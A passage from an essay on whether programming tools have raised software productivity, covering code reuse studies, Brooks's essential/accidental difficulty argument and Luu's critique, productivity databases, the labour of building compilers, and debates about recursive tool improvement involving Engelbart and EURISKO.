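A larger and more recent estimate comes from Meta, where some frameworks let engineers write a feature once for several apps and for both iPhones and Android phones. Beller and colleagues added up the average time that similar-sized changes took on each platform and compared the total with the time the shared version took. Across about 50,000 changes, sharing saved more than half the authoring time. The estimate assumes that Meta would otherwise have written every version, and that a fourth version would have taken as long as an average change, even though engineers could have copied ideas from the first three. It also leaves out the work of building the frameworks.

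### What reuse costs

These studies leave out most of the reuse in ordinary programming. Mohagheghi and Conradi excluded operating systems, language libraries and databases, although they note that almost all software depends on them. Only one of their eleven studies included open-source components, which anyone may use and change, and it covered just three components. They also mention a NASA report that open-source software had reduced in-house effort, but the report gave no figures. A company that downloads a free component pays nothing towards creating it, so it can gain from the first use if finding and integrating the component costs less than writing one. The saving across the industry could therefore be much larger than these studies measured, but they can't show how large.

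Reusing a component saves less work the more it has to be changed. In one study that Mohagheghi and Conradi reviewed, components reused unchanged needed 88 per cent less correction work than new ones, and slightly modified components needed 35 per cent less. Extensively modified components had about as many defects as new code. In another study, heavily revised modules took more effort to correct than any others, including new ones, because the revisions had destroyed the original design. Programmers who expect to change a component heavily may do better to write a new one.

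One study found that errors in reused components, even unchanged ones, were harder to correct than errors in new code, partly because developers knew their own new code better. Finding a suitable component also takes time. Some companies build searchable collections to help with this, but they have to fill them first. In one of the reviewed projects, developers produced less code per hour with reuse than without it until they had filled the collection. The review's cost estimates leave out these collections and training.

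Updating reused components takes work for as long as the program is in use. When a component's developers fix a fault or change how it works, every program that relies on it needs the new version, and somebody has to check that the update hasn't broken anything. A company that wrote its own component would have to maintain it too, so updates reduce the work saved by reuse only if they take more work than that maintenance would. This is most likely when a program uses a small part of a large component that changes often.

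## Is there a limit to what tools can save, and did the industry meet it?

Sellers of programming tools had been promising dramatic savings for thirty years when Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that most of the large savings had already been made. He reasoned that tools can remove only one of the two kinds of difficulty in software, and that they had already removed much of it.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

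Essential difficulty lies in working out what a program must do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from putting that design into a programming language and making it fit the machine. Brooks took the terms from Aristotle and used "accidental" to mean incidental. For a program that solves quadratic equations, deciding what to do when an equation has no real roots is essential, while picking storage cells for A, B and C is accidental.

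He gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard. Large programs contain few repeated parts, because programmers turn any two similar parts into one routine, so complexity grows faster than size. Programs have to conform to office procedures and other people's systems, which follow no common logic. Users keep asking for changes, and a successful program outlives the computer it was written for. Nobody can draw a program in one diagram, as an architect draws a floor plan, because its data, its order of steps and its dependencies all have different shapes.

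According to Brooks, the big past gains all came from removing accidental difficulty. Compilers freed programmers from managing registers, and time-sharing shortened the wait for results. The Unix and Interlisp programming environments made it easy to use separate programs together by providing common libraries and file formats. But each of these gains has a limit. A language can at most offer every concept the programmer already thinks in, and people don't notice further improvement once replies take less than about a tenth of a second.

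Brooks ranked high-level languages first and wrote that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but he gave no measurements to support this. In 1975 he had estimated from the Multics figures that the gain might be as much as fivefold, so his earlier upper estimate had become the minimum. General Motors' cost figure for FORTRAN was a factor of 2.5.

### The limit if half the work is essential

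Brooks wrote the time for a job as a sum over its tasks:

Time = Σ (frequency of each task × time it takes)

Fifty design decisions at 6 hours each, for example, take 300 hours however quickly a tool does the coding. By the formula for overall speed-up, tools that reduce only accidental difficulty can speed up the job by at most 1/(1 − a), where a is the accidental share of the work.

| Accidental share of the work | Largest possible speed-up |
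|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Brooks believed that essential work already took most of the time in 1986. If so, removing all the accidental work would less than double productivity. A tenfold gain would require at least nine tenths of the work to be accidental, which he doubted. He did not deny that the accidental share had once been large. If high-level languages brought a fivefold gain, at least 80 per cent of the work before them was accidental.

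A company can get around this limit by buying a finished program, which leaves it with fewer design decisions to make, even if it makes each one no faster. Brooks therefore thought the mass market for packaged software mattered more in the long run than any programming tool. He also recommended early prototypes, because clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it.

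His best-known claim was a forecast that no single development in technology or management would by itself bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. The forecast is much weaker than the limit. If half the work is essential, better tools for the other half can at most double productivity, however many there are. But the forecast could come true even if 99 per cent of the work were accidental, as long as nobody invented the right tool within those ten years.

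### Luu's reply

The software engineer Dan Luu rejects Brooks's limit in *Against essential and accidental complexity*. He argues that Brooks would have had to know how much work every possible future tool could remove to state the limit correctly. Instead, Brooks judged each kind of tool he knew to be unpromising or nearly exhausted.

Several of those judgements turned out badly. Brooks expected little further improvement from programming languages, but soon afterwards scripting languages became popular and languages that manage memory automatically took over most programming. He did not mention fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail. He doubted that artificial intelligence would help, partly because the techniques for recognising speech and images had little in common, but neural networks were later used for both.

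Luu's second argument is that tools make new projects possible. For one task, Luu queried about 100 petabytes of records on how a company's software used its machines. Each query took about a year of processor time, spread over so many machines that the answer arrived in minutes. Luu calculates that doing a year of an ordinary 1986 processor's work in five minutes would have taken about ten Cray-2 supercomputers. By one count, only 27 were ever built. Nobody in 1986 would have said that accidental difficulty was holding this job up, because nobody would have considered attempting it.

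Luu thinks essential difficulty made up less than 1 per cent of the job, even with modern tools. A smaller task, sorting through about a terabyte of server logs, went at least ten times faster than a comparable one would have in 1986. Almost all of its difficulty was still accidental, since no code would have been needed if the log format had been more uniform.

Luu also doubts that anyone can separate essential difficulty from accidental difficulty. Brooks accepted that buying a component reduces essential work. But if a language adds the same component as a built-in feature, that improvement to the language reduces essential work too.

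The first argument is convincing, and it leaves Brooks's limit without a number. Luu's numbers are no firmer, because they are one engineer's impressions of a few tasks. Those tasks are mostly moving and searching data, which faster hardware and better libraries make much easier. Someone who designs tax systems might report a very different share. The second argument changes the question, because new kinds of work, such as the larger programs that Ryckman saw people write in FORTRAN, have no earlier completion time to compare with.

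### How slow merging held up Windows 2000

Luu's main industrial example is Windows 2000, which Microsoft finished in December 1999. Microsoft's Mark Lucovsky reports in *Windows A Software Engineering Odyssey* that between the first version of Windows NT in 1993 and Windows 2000, the team grew from 200 developers to 1,400 and the code from 6 million lines to 29 million.

The developers shared their work through a version control system, which stores and combines everyone's changes. Microsoft's system had no branches, which are parallel copies that a team can change on its own and merge later, so all 1,400 developers submitted their changes to one main copy. Staff in a central build lab approved each change by hand, at about 100 a day, or one for every 14 developers. Setting up a new machine took a week, and keeping it up to date took two hours a day.

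A mistake that broke the shared copy could hold up everyone, and such breaks became far more disruptive as the team grew. In 1993, by Lucovsky's figures, each of the 200 developers broke the copy about twice a year. That came to about one break a day, which took 20 minutes to repair. By Windows 2000, each of the 1,400 developers broke it four times a year and a repair took 40 minutes, which came to 15 breaks and about 10 hours of repairs a day. The team had grown sevenfold and the daily repair time thirtyfold.

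Microsoft chose a new system in 1999 that gave each team its own branch. The daily update then took five minutes instead of two hours, and setting up a machine took three hours instead of a week. By 2017, after another change of system, Windows had about 4,000 engineers, according to OSnews, and they sent in 8,500 sets of changes a day, or about two each, according to Slashdot's *Windows Switch To Git Almost Complete*. Comparing this with 1999 overstates the benefit of the new tools, because engineers could send these changes to any of 4,400 branches, while the earlier 100 all went into the main copy.

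Luu infers that a tenfold speed-up was still available from better version control, testing and hardware. That is believable for merging, but the figures support a smaller gain for the whole job. Cutting a two-hour update to five minutes frees 115 minutes of an eight-hour day, which makes a developer at most 1.3 times as productive. Ending the queue for the main copy probably saved more time, but Lucovsky gives no figure for finished features.

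Brooks also came closer to anticipating this than Luu acknowledges. He wrote that the biggest gain left in programming environments might come from databases that track details for a group of collaborators, but he wrongly expected only a marginal return from such tools. He also attributed the difficulty of communicating within a large team to the essential complexity of software, yet here a tool relieved a good part of that difficulty.

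### What Brooks conceded in 1995

In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, written nine years after the essay, Brooks (1995) estimated that the accidental part was about half of the work or less. He called this only his opinion and said that measurement could in principle settle it. He added that nobody had claimed the share was as high as nine tenths, though Luu later did.

He conceded that he had underestimated how far customers could adapt packaged software and how much that mattered to them. By 1995 he also thought he had been too optimistic in 1986, when he expected the innovations then under way to bring a combined tenfold gain.

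The consultants he asked gave very different figures. Capers Jones thought that, after ten years of structured methods, equivalent COBOL programs cost a third as much to write. Ed Yourdon saw fivefold improvements from workstations and software tools, while Tom DeMarco had seen no organisation improve tenfold. None of these was a controlled measurement. But if Yourdon's figure were typical, at least 80 per cent of the earlier work must have been accidental, and Brooks's limit for 1986 would be wrong.

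Brooks continued to defend the distinction between essential and accidental difficulties. The computer scientist David Harel had imagined the same essay appearing in 1952, when its pessimism would have proved badly mistaken. Brooks replied that the comparison failed because nobody in 1952 could have denied that accidental difficulties took up much of the effort. Backus's memories of the period weaken that reply, because they suggest that many programmers would have considered essential much of the work that the FORTRAN compiler took over a few years later.

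So Brooks was right about the arithmetic, and his ten-year forecast held. But neither he nor Luu established how much of the work is essential, and people have misjudged that before.

### How much of the work is coding?

Records of how developers spend their time can at least put an upper limit on how much time a tool for one activity could save. Brooks's rule of thumb from IBM was that coding takes a sixth of a project. In Portman's logs at ICL, programming and debugging filled half the working week.

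A third estimate follows from *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* (2017) by Reifer, who has collected data from more than 100 software organisations. He warns that productivity looks 40 to 60 per cent higher if one counts only the work from detailed design through testing. That work must therefore take 63 to 71 per cent of the total effort (1/1.6 to 1/1.4).

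| Work that a perfect tool would eliminate | Share of the total | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (Brooks) | 17% of a project | 1.2 |
| Programming and debugging (Portman) | 50% of the working week | 2 |
| Detailed design, coding and testing (Reifer) | 63 to 71% of a project | 2.7 to 3.5 |

None of these shares measures how much of the work was accidental. A programmer who discovers while coding that the specification omits a case is doing essential work, and the two hours a Windows developer spent waiting for an update were accidental even though they weren't spent coding. But the records show that a tool that only writes code would speed up a typical project only slightly. To pass Brooks's limit of 2, a tool would also have to take over design or testing.

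### Fifty years of productivity figures

If new tools had kept bringing gains as large as FORTRAN's, databases of completed projects should show a steep rise in productivity. The longest careful series comes from Finland. Maxwell and Forselius (2000), in *Benchmarking Software Development Productivity*, analysed 206 business projects that 26 companies had started between 1978 and 1994. They compared the influences on productivity but did not estimate a trend. The company that did the work accounted for 45 per cent of the variation and the customer's industry for 36 per cent, in separate analyses. Programming language had no significant effect, perhaps because the projects used 90 different combinations of languages and most of the common ones included COBOL.

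Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, extended the data to cover 602 projects up to 2003. Average productivity rose by about a third, from 0.177 function points per hour in the 1978–94 projects to 0.233 in those from 1997 on. That is 2 to 3 per cent a year, depending on which years are taken as typical of each group.

The gain varied widely between industries. Productivity doubled in banking, from 0.116 to 0.237, and did not change in manufacturing, where it was already 0.337. If each industry had kept its earlier share of the projects, the overall gain would have been about 40 per cent. After allowing for industry and project type, Premraj and colleagues found that productivity improved most clearly up to the early 1990s, declined until about 1997, then recovered more gently and levelled off.

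The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) reported in *Global IT Industry Productivity Is Worse Now Than It Was 20 Years Ago* (2011) that productivity fell by 66 per cent between 1989 and 2009 in its collection of nearly 6,000 projects. However, the size of the fall depends heavily on which projects one counts. Lavazza and colleagues kept only projects with good data from the same database and found that, for new systems, mean productivity was 21 per cent lower after 1996 than before, and median productivity only 11 per cent lower.

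QSM, which sells software for estimating projects, reports almost no change in productivity. Its *Long Term Trends in Software Development* covers more than 10,000 business projects since 1980 and rates each one on a productivity index based on its size, effort and duration. The index peaked in the 1990s and has been flat since 2000. QSM suspects that the peak was partly artificial, because companies were then repairing old programs for the year 2000, which took little design work.

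Reifer compared projects from about 2000 with 1,000 projects from the following decade and found steady growth. His figures are hard to check because the companies' data are confidential and he converted many function-point counts into lines of code.

| Data | Period | Unit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell and Forselius | 1978–94 | Function points per hour | Trend not estimated |
| Premraj and colleagues | 1978–94 to 1997–2003 | Function points per hour | Up by a third, or 2 to 3% a year |
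| ISBSG | 1989–2009 | Function points or similar units per developer-month | Down 66%, or about 5% a year |
| Lavazza and colleagues, new systems | Up to 1996, and after | Function points per hour | Mean down 21%, median down 11% |
| QSM | 1980s to 2010s | Productivity index | From 14.9 to 14.4 |
| Reifer, commercial projects | 2000–2010 | Equivalent lines of code per staff-month | Up 31.8%, or 2.8% a year |
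| Reifer, defence projects | 2000–2010 | Equivalent lines of code per staff-month | Up 17.1%, or 1.6% a year |

These series disagree even about the direction of change, and none of them follows a random sample of the industry. But none comes near the tenfold gain in a decade that Brooks forecast would not happen. They cannot test his limit, though, because productivity growing at 2.5 per cent a year takes 28 years to double. An industry could improve at that rate for decades without anyone learning whether the ceiling is twice the old level or a hundred times it.

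QSM's averages are consistent with the constant-lines rule from the 1980s through the 2000s. Dividing the average amount of new and modified code by the average effort gives 4.2 lines per hour in the 1980s, 4.6 in the 1990s and 4.5 in the 2000s, although Java had replaced COBOL as the most common language. The rate then fell to 2.8 in the 2010s, which suggests that something other than the number of lines was taking up more of the time.

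### What software prices add

Prices are another place to look for gains, because competition should pass some of the savings on to buyers. The official US price index for software fell by 1.8 per cent a year from 2007 to 2022, according to Fleming (2024). Fleming also cites estimates by the economists Byrne and Corrado, who found faster declines: 5.5 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004, 3.5 per cent from 2004 to 2008 and 4.1 per cent from 2008 to 2014. At those rates, the price of software in 2014 would be about 38 per cent of its 1994 level.

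The official index is weak evidence about productivity because government statisticians build it largely from licence prices and programmers' wages, with an adjustment for assumed productivity growth. When wages rise by 3 per cent and the statisticians assume that productivity grows by 1 per cent, the wage-based part of the index rises by about 2 per cent, even if programmers actually became 5 per cent more productive.

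The declines in software prices that Byrne and Corrado report imply faster progress than the project databases do. If programmers' pay rises by 3 per cent a year while software prices fall by 4 per cent, and nothing else changes, output per programmer must be growing by about 7 per cent a year. But prices can also fall because more copies are sold. A program that costs 10 million dollars to write costs each of 10,000 buyers 1,000 dollars, or each of 100,000 buyers 100 dollars. Brooks wrote in 1986 that using n copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by n. A database that records function points per hour counts the program once, however many people use it.

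### Why projects can look no faster

Reuse can lower measured productivity even when the customer gets more for the same money, because QSM counts only new and modified code. Suppose one team writes a 100-unit program in ten months, and another team later builds the same program in two and a half months by downloading 80 units and writing 20. The customer gets the program four times as fast, but measured productivity drops from 10 units a month to 8, because the second team also had to understand, connect and test the downloaded parts.

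Packaged software probably also left programmers with harder work. In Brooks's example, a company that bought a $2 million computer in 1960 could justify spending another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. A company that bought a $50,000 machine in the 1980s could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit a package. As packages took over standard jobs like payroll, programmers increasingly worked on projects that no package covered.

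Users also came to expect more reliable and secure software, which takes work that function points barely measure. Lavazza and colleagues think growing complexity and demands such as security are the most likely reason for the decline they found. According to ISBSG, almost none of its projects used formal quality assurance in the early 1990s, and close to 80 per cent did by 2008. Microsoft had 140 testers for 200 developers on the first Windows NT and 1,700 testers for 1,400 developers on Windows 2000.

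Improving software quality can lower measured productivity by as much as a decade of progress raises it. Reifer estimates that a telecommunications company could raise its measured productivity by 18 to 40 per cent just by releasing software with three to ten defects per thousand lines instead of one to three. A company that used better tools to reduce defects could therefore improve its product considerably and report no gain in productivity. QSM's data suggest that some companies did this. In its first month of use, the typical new system ran for 3.5 days between defects in the 1980s and for 5.4 days in the 2010s.

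Programs also grew, as Ryckman had seen happen with FORTRAN, even though the average project in QSM's database delivered about 67 per cent less new and modified code in the 2010s than in the early 1980s. That figure measures the code delivered by each project, not the size of the whole program. Companies now release software in smaller instalments, and about two thirds of the projects QSM could classify were enhancements to existing systems. Adding a feature to a large system means first understanding the existing code, so each new line can take longer even with a better editor and compiler.

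Cheaper software can also increase the number of programmers. If the cost of a program halves and customers order three times as many, employment rises by half, whereas if they order the same number as before, half the programmers are no longer needed. The Windows team grew from 200 developers to about 4,000 engineers while its tools improved, and there are far more programmers overall than in the 1950s. Better tools were only part of the cause. Brooks put the improvement in hardware for a given price at perhaps a hundredfold per decade, which made many more programs worth writing, regardless of the tools used.

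Fast hiring can lower average output per programmer even when existing programmers get faster. Suppose a company's 100 programmers each become 20 per cent faster, and the company hires 100 beginners who work at half the old pace. Total output rises by 70 per cent, but output per programmer falls by 15 per cent.

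## Did better tools speed up the making of still better tools?

The project databases mostly cover business software, so they can't show whether better tools helped people make still better ones. Compilers allow a more direct test, because programmers can use one compiler to write the next, and some programmers recorded how much work that took. If the gains compounded, compilers of the same quality should have taken less and less work to build.

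### Eighteen man-years or one summer

The FORTRAN compiler took about 18 man-years, and Backus gave its length as about 25,000 instructions. Perlis put the labour at 25 man-years and compared it with the summer his graduate student had spent on a version of the IT compiler. On those figures, FORTRAN took 70 to 100 times as much work. FORTRAN's team had to invent methods of optimisation, whereas IT didn't optimise and the student could follow Perlis's design. Better tools can't explain the difference in labour, because the two compilers were written within a few years of each other.

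The labour of writing a compiler had fallen a long way by 1962, again with little help from tools. The Shape of Code's *21 Algol 60 compilers in 1962* (2024) reviews a survey of about 21 compilers for ALGOL 60, a language published two years earlier, and its close relatives. The median compiler took 2 man-years, a ninth of the labour that went into the FORTRAN compiler. Its makers probably still used punched cards or paper tape, on computers with tens of kilobytes of memory. Fourteen of the teams surveyed called their version a "true subset" of ALGOL, so they had left out parts of the language.

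The largest effort in the survey was more than 300 times the smallest. One compiler took three months, apparently because somebody adapted an existing one to a similar machine. The System Development Corporation reported spending 80 man-years on compilers for its own language, JOVIAL, for five machines.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program, so its author can write it in the language it translates. An older compiler, or a small one written by hand, turns the new compiler's source into machine code. From then on the compiler can translate its own source, and its author can extend it without going back to assembly language. Programmers call this bootstrapping.

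The US Navy Electronics Laboratory used bootstrapping to move NELIAC, a language based on ALGOL, to another computer. Masterson (1960), in *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC*, describes three compilers. The first ran on a Univac machine called the COUNTESS and produced code for that machine. The laboratory used this compiler to compile a second, which also ran on the COUNTESS but produced code for the Control Data 1604. The second then compiled a third, which ran on the 1604. *A NELIAC-generated 7090-1401 compiler* reports that by 1961 this method had produced NELIAC systems for several machines, all descended from the 1958 original.

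JOVIAL's makers combined bootstrapping with reuse. They split the compiler into what programmers now call a front end, which reads the source language, and a back end, which produces machine code. Shaw says in *Jovial and its Documentation* that they wrote both almost entirely in JOVIAL, and that compilers for three computers used essentially the same front end. A compiler was 50,000 or 60,000 machine instructions long, and getting one running on a new machine took an estimated five man-years.

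That is about 11,000 instructions per man-year, compared with 1,400 for the FORTRAN compiler. The high-level language explains some of the difference, but the people adding support for a new machine also had a finished front end, while FORTRAN's team had no earlier optimising compiler to learn from. If each of the five back ends in the survey took five man-years, they took 25 of the 80 man-years in total, and the other 55 went on work that the machines shared.

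Bootstrapping let compiler writers work in a high-level language instead of assembly language, which gave them much the same advantage that FORTRAN had given engineers. But a team can make that switch only once, so one that already writes its JOVIAL compiler in JOVIAL can't save more work this way.

### Theory, shared code and lower ambitions

The part of a compiler called the parser works out the structure of each statement, for instance that A + B*C means multiplying before adding. In 1965 Donald Knuth published LR parsing, a method that works for a large class of programming languages, and other people used theory of this kind to build parser generators. With a parser generator called YACC, a programmer writes rules such as "an expression can be an expression, a plus sign and a term" and attaches a routine to each rule, and YACC then generates the parser.

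With YACC, programmers still had to write the routines that checked a program's meaning and produced machine code. *An Overview of the Production Quality Compiler-Compiler Project* (Leverett, Cattell and colleagues, 1979) describes a project to automate that work too, so that a new optimising compiler would take about three man-months. The paper reports that most compilers at the time did no significant optimisation, and that good optimising ones still took years and a lot of labour. Twenty-two years after FORTRAN, people were still writing by hand the part of a compiler that had taken most of the FORTRAN team's effort.

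Parser generators made simple compilers much easier to write. *Compilers*, a set of course notes from East Carolina University, credits the theory of computing with producing tools that turned a small compiler into a course project. This is weak evidence that better tools led to still better ones, because Knuth's parsing method was mathematics and he could have worked it out without a better compiler. acmqueue (2018) describes a clearer case, META II, a program for writing compilers. It was small enough to write by hand in assembly language, and its users could then write a larger compiler with it.

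Shared code saved more labour than parser generators did. The portable C compiler of the 1970s kept its machine-specific parts separate, so moving it to a new computer meant changing about 20 per cent of the code. Leverett and colleagues estimated that this took about three man-months, but the compiler's original author did the work himself, and the compiler optimised only small stretches of a program at a time.

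Many compilers now share LLVM, a free framework that supplies an optimiser and back ends for common processors. In 2016 an electronics firm asked the consultancy Embecosm for a C compiler for its own signal-processing chip. A team of five adapted LLVM in 120 engineer-days, about half a year's work for one person. Embecosm's *How Much Does a Compiler Cost?* (2018) attributes this speed partly to the team's experience and partly to the thousands of engineer-years others had put into the open-source tools. Cummins, a compiler researcher, counted 1,210 contributors and 6.9 million lines of code in LLVM and its tests in 2019. A standard cost model estimated the code's value from the line count at 530 million dollars.

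The customer stopped before full production testing because the compiler already did everything the customer needed. According to Embecosm, which sells the service, a thoroughly tested compiler for outside users takes one to three engineer-years. The median ALGOL compiler took about the same effort in 1962, but the modern compiler handles larger languages and optimises far better.

Two readers of The Shape of Code supplied a similar comparison for COBOL. In 1967, Greg Hayes worked on a compiler that took ten people a year to write in assembly language. They were lucky to get two compilations a day. James Lowden's team is writing a COBOL front end for GCC, a free collection of compilers with shared back ends. By 2024 the team was compiling its code about 100 times a day and had spent about 8 man-years. Lowden remarked that only the time hadn't changed. However, COBOL has grown a great deal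 since 1967, so his team is writing a bigger product.

The programmer's skill matters too. Wclodius (1999), in *Shopping for a Compiler Project Idea*, estimated that a Fortran 95 compiler would take at least about one man-year, because Malcolm Cohen had written the first Fortran 90 compiler in that time. But Cohen was exceptionally able and had spent years building tools to analyse Fortran programs. His compiler also produced C, so someone else's compiler generated the machine code and did most of the optimisation.

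Some low figures also leave out the time it takes to make a compiler reliable. In *time to write a compiler*, an online discussion, a programmer described writing a C front end for the computer maker Data General and connecting it to the company's existing optimiser. He had a reasonable compiler after about nine months, but it took another couple of years to become completely reliable.

| Compiler | Labour | Starting point | Scope |
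|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN, 1957 | 18 to 25 man-years | An assembler | Whole compiler, with strong optimisation |
| A version of IT, 1950s | One summer | Perlis's design | No optimisation |
| ALGOL 60, 1962 | 2 man-years (median) | A published language definition | Often only part of the language |
| JOVIAL for a new machine | 5 man-years | A finished front end | Back end |
| COBOL, 1967 | 10 man-years | An assembler | Whole compiler |
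| Portable C for a new machine, 1970s | 3 man-months | Four fifths of the code | Little optimisation |
| Fortran 90, first compiler | 1 man-year | The author's earlier tools and a C compiler | Output in C, little optimisation |
| C for one firm's chip, 2016 | 120 engineer-days | LLVM | Not fully tested |
| COBOL for GCC, up to 2024 | 8 man-years so far | GCC's optimiser and back ends | Front end |

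The labour needed to build each compiler in the table is much more closely related to the compiler's scope and starting point than to its date. The compilers that took the least labour either reused most of an earlier one or did much less than the FORTRAN compiler. Tools let people do more with each man-year, and people mostly used the labour they saved to build larger languages and better compilers. The table gives no sign that the labour for a whole new compiler kept falling from one generation to the next.

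### The 25 per cent limit

An optimising compiler that compiles itself benefits from its own optimisations. When Dennis Ritchie, who created C, added an optimisation to such a compiler, the source code grew, but the compiled compiler could shrink, because the new optimisation applied to the compiler too. Why doesn't this go on for ever, with a better compiler producing a still better one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that a compiler gains speed only once from compiling itself. If a compiler makes every program 20 per cent faster, using it on its own source produces a copy that runs 20 per cent faster. Compiling the same source again with that copy brings no further gain, because the copy follows the same rules as the original and produces the same output, only sooner.

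Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler with so many possible optimisations to try that it always runs out of time. A faster copy of it would try more of them before the deadline and so produce better code. Suppose, as he admitted was unrealistic, that 20 per cent more searching finds 20 per cent more improvement. The original finds a gain of 20 per cent. The copy runs 1.2 times as fast, so it finds 1.2 × 20 = 24 per cent. The next finds 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 per cent, and the one after that 24.96. The speeds approach

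1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

and never pass it. Each round adds only a fifth as much as the round before.

That fifth is the feedback factor, k. If the first gain is g and k stays the same, the rounds add g, kg, k²g, and so on, which sum to g / (1 − k) when k is below 1. In the table, g is 20 per cent.

| Feedback factor k | Total gain after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
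| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 200% |
| 1 | No limit: every round adds another 20 points |
| 1.5 | No limit: every round adds more than the last |

The total is very sensitive to k when k is close to 1. Raising k from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 15 points to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit on the total. In practice k also usually falls from one round to the next, because people tend to make the easy improvements first.

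Tools can keep improving for decades with k below 1, as long as people keep contributing new ideas. If researchers' own ideas would add 4 points a year and k is 0.2, feedback eventually raises this to 4 / (1 − 0.2) = 5 points a year. Such feedback makes progress somewhat faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating. So steady improvement in compilers isn't evidence that k was 1 or more.

### Doubling every eighteen years

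The gain from self-compilation depends on how fast optimisation improves. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4 per cent a year. Under the version of Moore's law he had in mind, computer speed doubles every 18 months.

*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains where the 18 years came from. Proebsting supposed that optimisation had made programs about four times faster over about 36 years of research, which is two doublings, or one every 18 years. He chose round numbers to echo Moore's law, so his law began as a half-serious estimate.

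Scott tested this by running two standard sets of test programs, compiled with and without optimisation, on a workstation of the late 1990s. Optimisation made the eight programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times faster on average. It made the scientific programs 8.1 times faster on average, with individual results from 3.5 to 17.3. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, these gains amount to a doubling of speed about every 26 years for the first group and every 15 for the second. Hardware was improving by about 60 per cent a year.

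The test understates progress in one respect, because Scott's C compiler still used some fairly sophisticated methods with optimisation switched off. But dividing by 45 years overstates it, because that assumes compilers started with no optimisation, and the FORTRAN compiler of 1957 already had a good deal. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) raises the further problem that hardware designers eventually build some optimisations into the processor, where they count as hardware progress.

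A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared actual compilers of different ages. Its author compiled an 8,500-line graphics library with LLVM versions from 2010 and 2020 and ran both results on the same computer. Proebsting's law predicts a speed gain of about 50 per cent over that period, but the newer compiler's code was mostly 10 to 20 per cent faster, and a few routines were slower. The author called the test unscientific, and he had already tuned the library carefully, which left less for any compiler to improve.

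The newer version also took about 2.2 times as long to compile the library with full optimisation. Searching for further optimisations added several times as much compile time as LLVM saved over the decade through better optimisation of its own code. Unlike the faster compiler in Yudkowsky's example, which does more in the same time, LLVM took longer to do more.

Proebsting concluded that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity than on faster code. Scott notes that the two are hard to separate, citing an argument from Bill Pugh, another compiler researcher, that optimisation lets programmers use convenient language features without slowing their programs. This is how FORTRAN won over its first users.

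### Engelbart's plan to improve the improvers

Most compiler writers wanted a working compiler, and any help it gave later compiler writers was a by-product. Douglas Engelbart sought this feedback deliberately. In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed that a team build computer tools for intellectual work, use them to build better tools, and repeat. His team went on to develop the mouse, a working system of linked documents and forerunners of today's graphical interfaces. In 1968 he demonstrated many of these, along with video conferencing, to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco.

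The economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson had imagined a company, UberTool, that would improve its own tools so quickly that it could "take over the world". He wrote that Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart had seen early that computer tools could improve one another, had been right about what many of them would look like, and had led a skilled team for years. Hanson asked what odds an observer at the time should have given him.

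Yudkowsky replied on Overcoming Bias that such a plan could not have worked, because the tools helped with too little of the labour. Engelbart had praised cutting and pasting text on a screen, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If he overestimated tenfold how much of that work is struggling with a typewriter, a writer he expected to become 20 per cent more productive would gain only 2 per cent. The same would hold for someone inventing the next tool.

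His other argument is that a small team produces little of the progress it uses. If it produces only 1 per cent and gets the rest from people who don't have its tool, a tool that makes the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a per cent. So k can be tiny even when the tool is good. The team can sell the tool to those outsiders, but then they all benefit and the team doesn't pull ahead.

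Yudkowsky had suggested elsewhere in the exchange that a computer gives its user perhaps a 10 per cent advantage. Hanson found it hard to believe that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950 without them, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that computers obviously help much more with some tasks, but that what counts is the part of the gain that goes into making further tools.

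Hanson was surely right that 10 per cent is too low for programming. FORTRAN alone cut the cost of a working program by a factor of two to four, and people who write compilers are programmers too. But Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on a figure that low. A tool that doubles the speed of toolmaking once, and leads to no further gain, has a k of zero. None of the numbers in the exchange came from measurements, so we can't tell from it how large k was for Engelbart's team.

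Hanson also questioned whether this kind of feedback was unusual. He argued that many important innovations have let people deliberately improve something new, and that each has made it easier to improve everything else, yet growth rates have very rarely changed. On this view, feedback from tools is an ordinary part of economic growth, and the historical growth rate already includes it.

One reader thought Engelbart's plan had more or less succeeded, except that the whole industry had carried it out instead of one team. He pointed out that nobody could lay out a processor with two billion transistors without using the previous generation of processors. This is a good example of a new tool depending on its predecessor, but it doesn't establish that k was above 1, because each new processor also took the work of many engineers.

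Another reader offered a more practical explanation of why Engelbart's own team did not pull ahead. The team expected people to learn a special one-handed keyboard, which few ever did, so it could not gain much from selling its tools. It was also probably not strong in business.

### EURISKO

Engelbart's loop included people, but Douglas Lenat tried to build one inside a program. His EURISKO, which he worked on in the early 1980s, solved problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some of these were for inventing and changing heuristics, and they could also apply to themselves. For example, the program started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said most of the intellectual effort went into finding a way to write the heuristics so that they could change one another and usually still work.

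Lenat applied EURISKO to designing computer chips and to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. EURISKO produced a fleet that won the championship, although it had never played a human. Lenat deserves part of the credit because he helped weed out bad heuristics.

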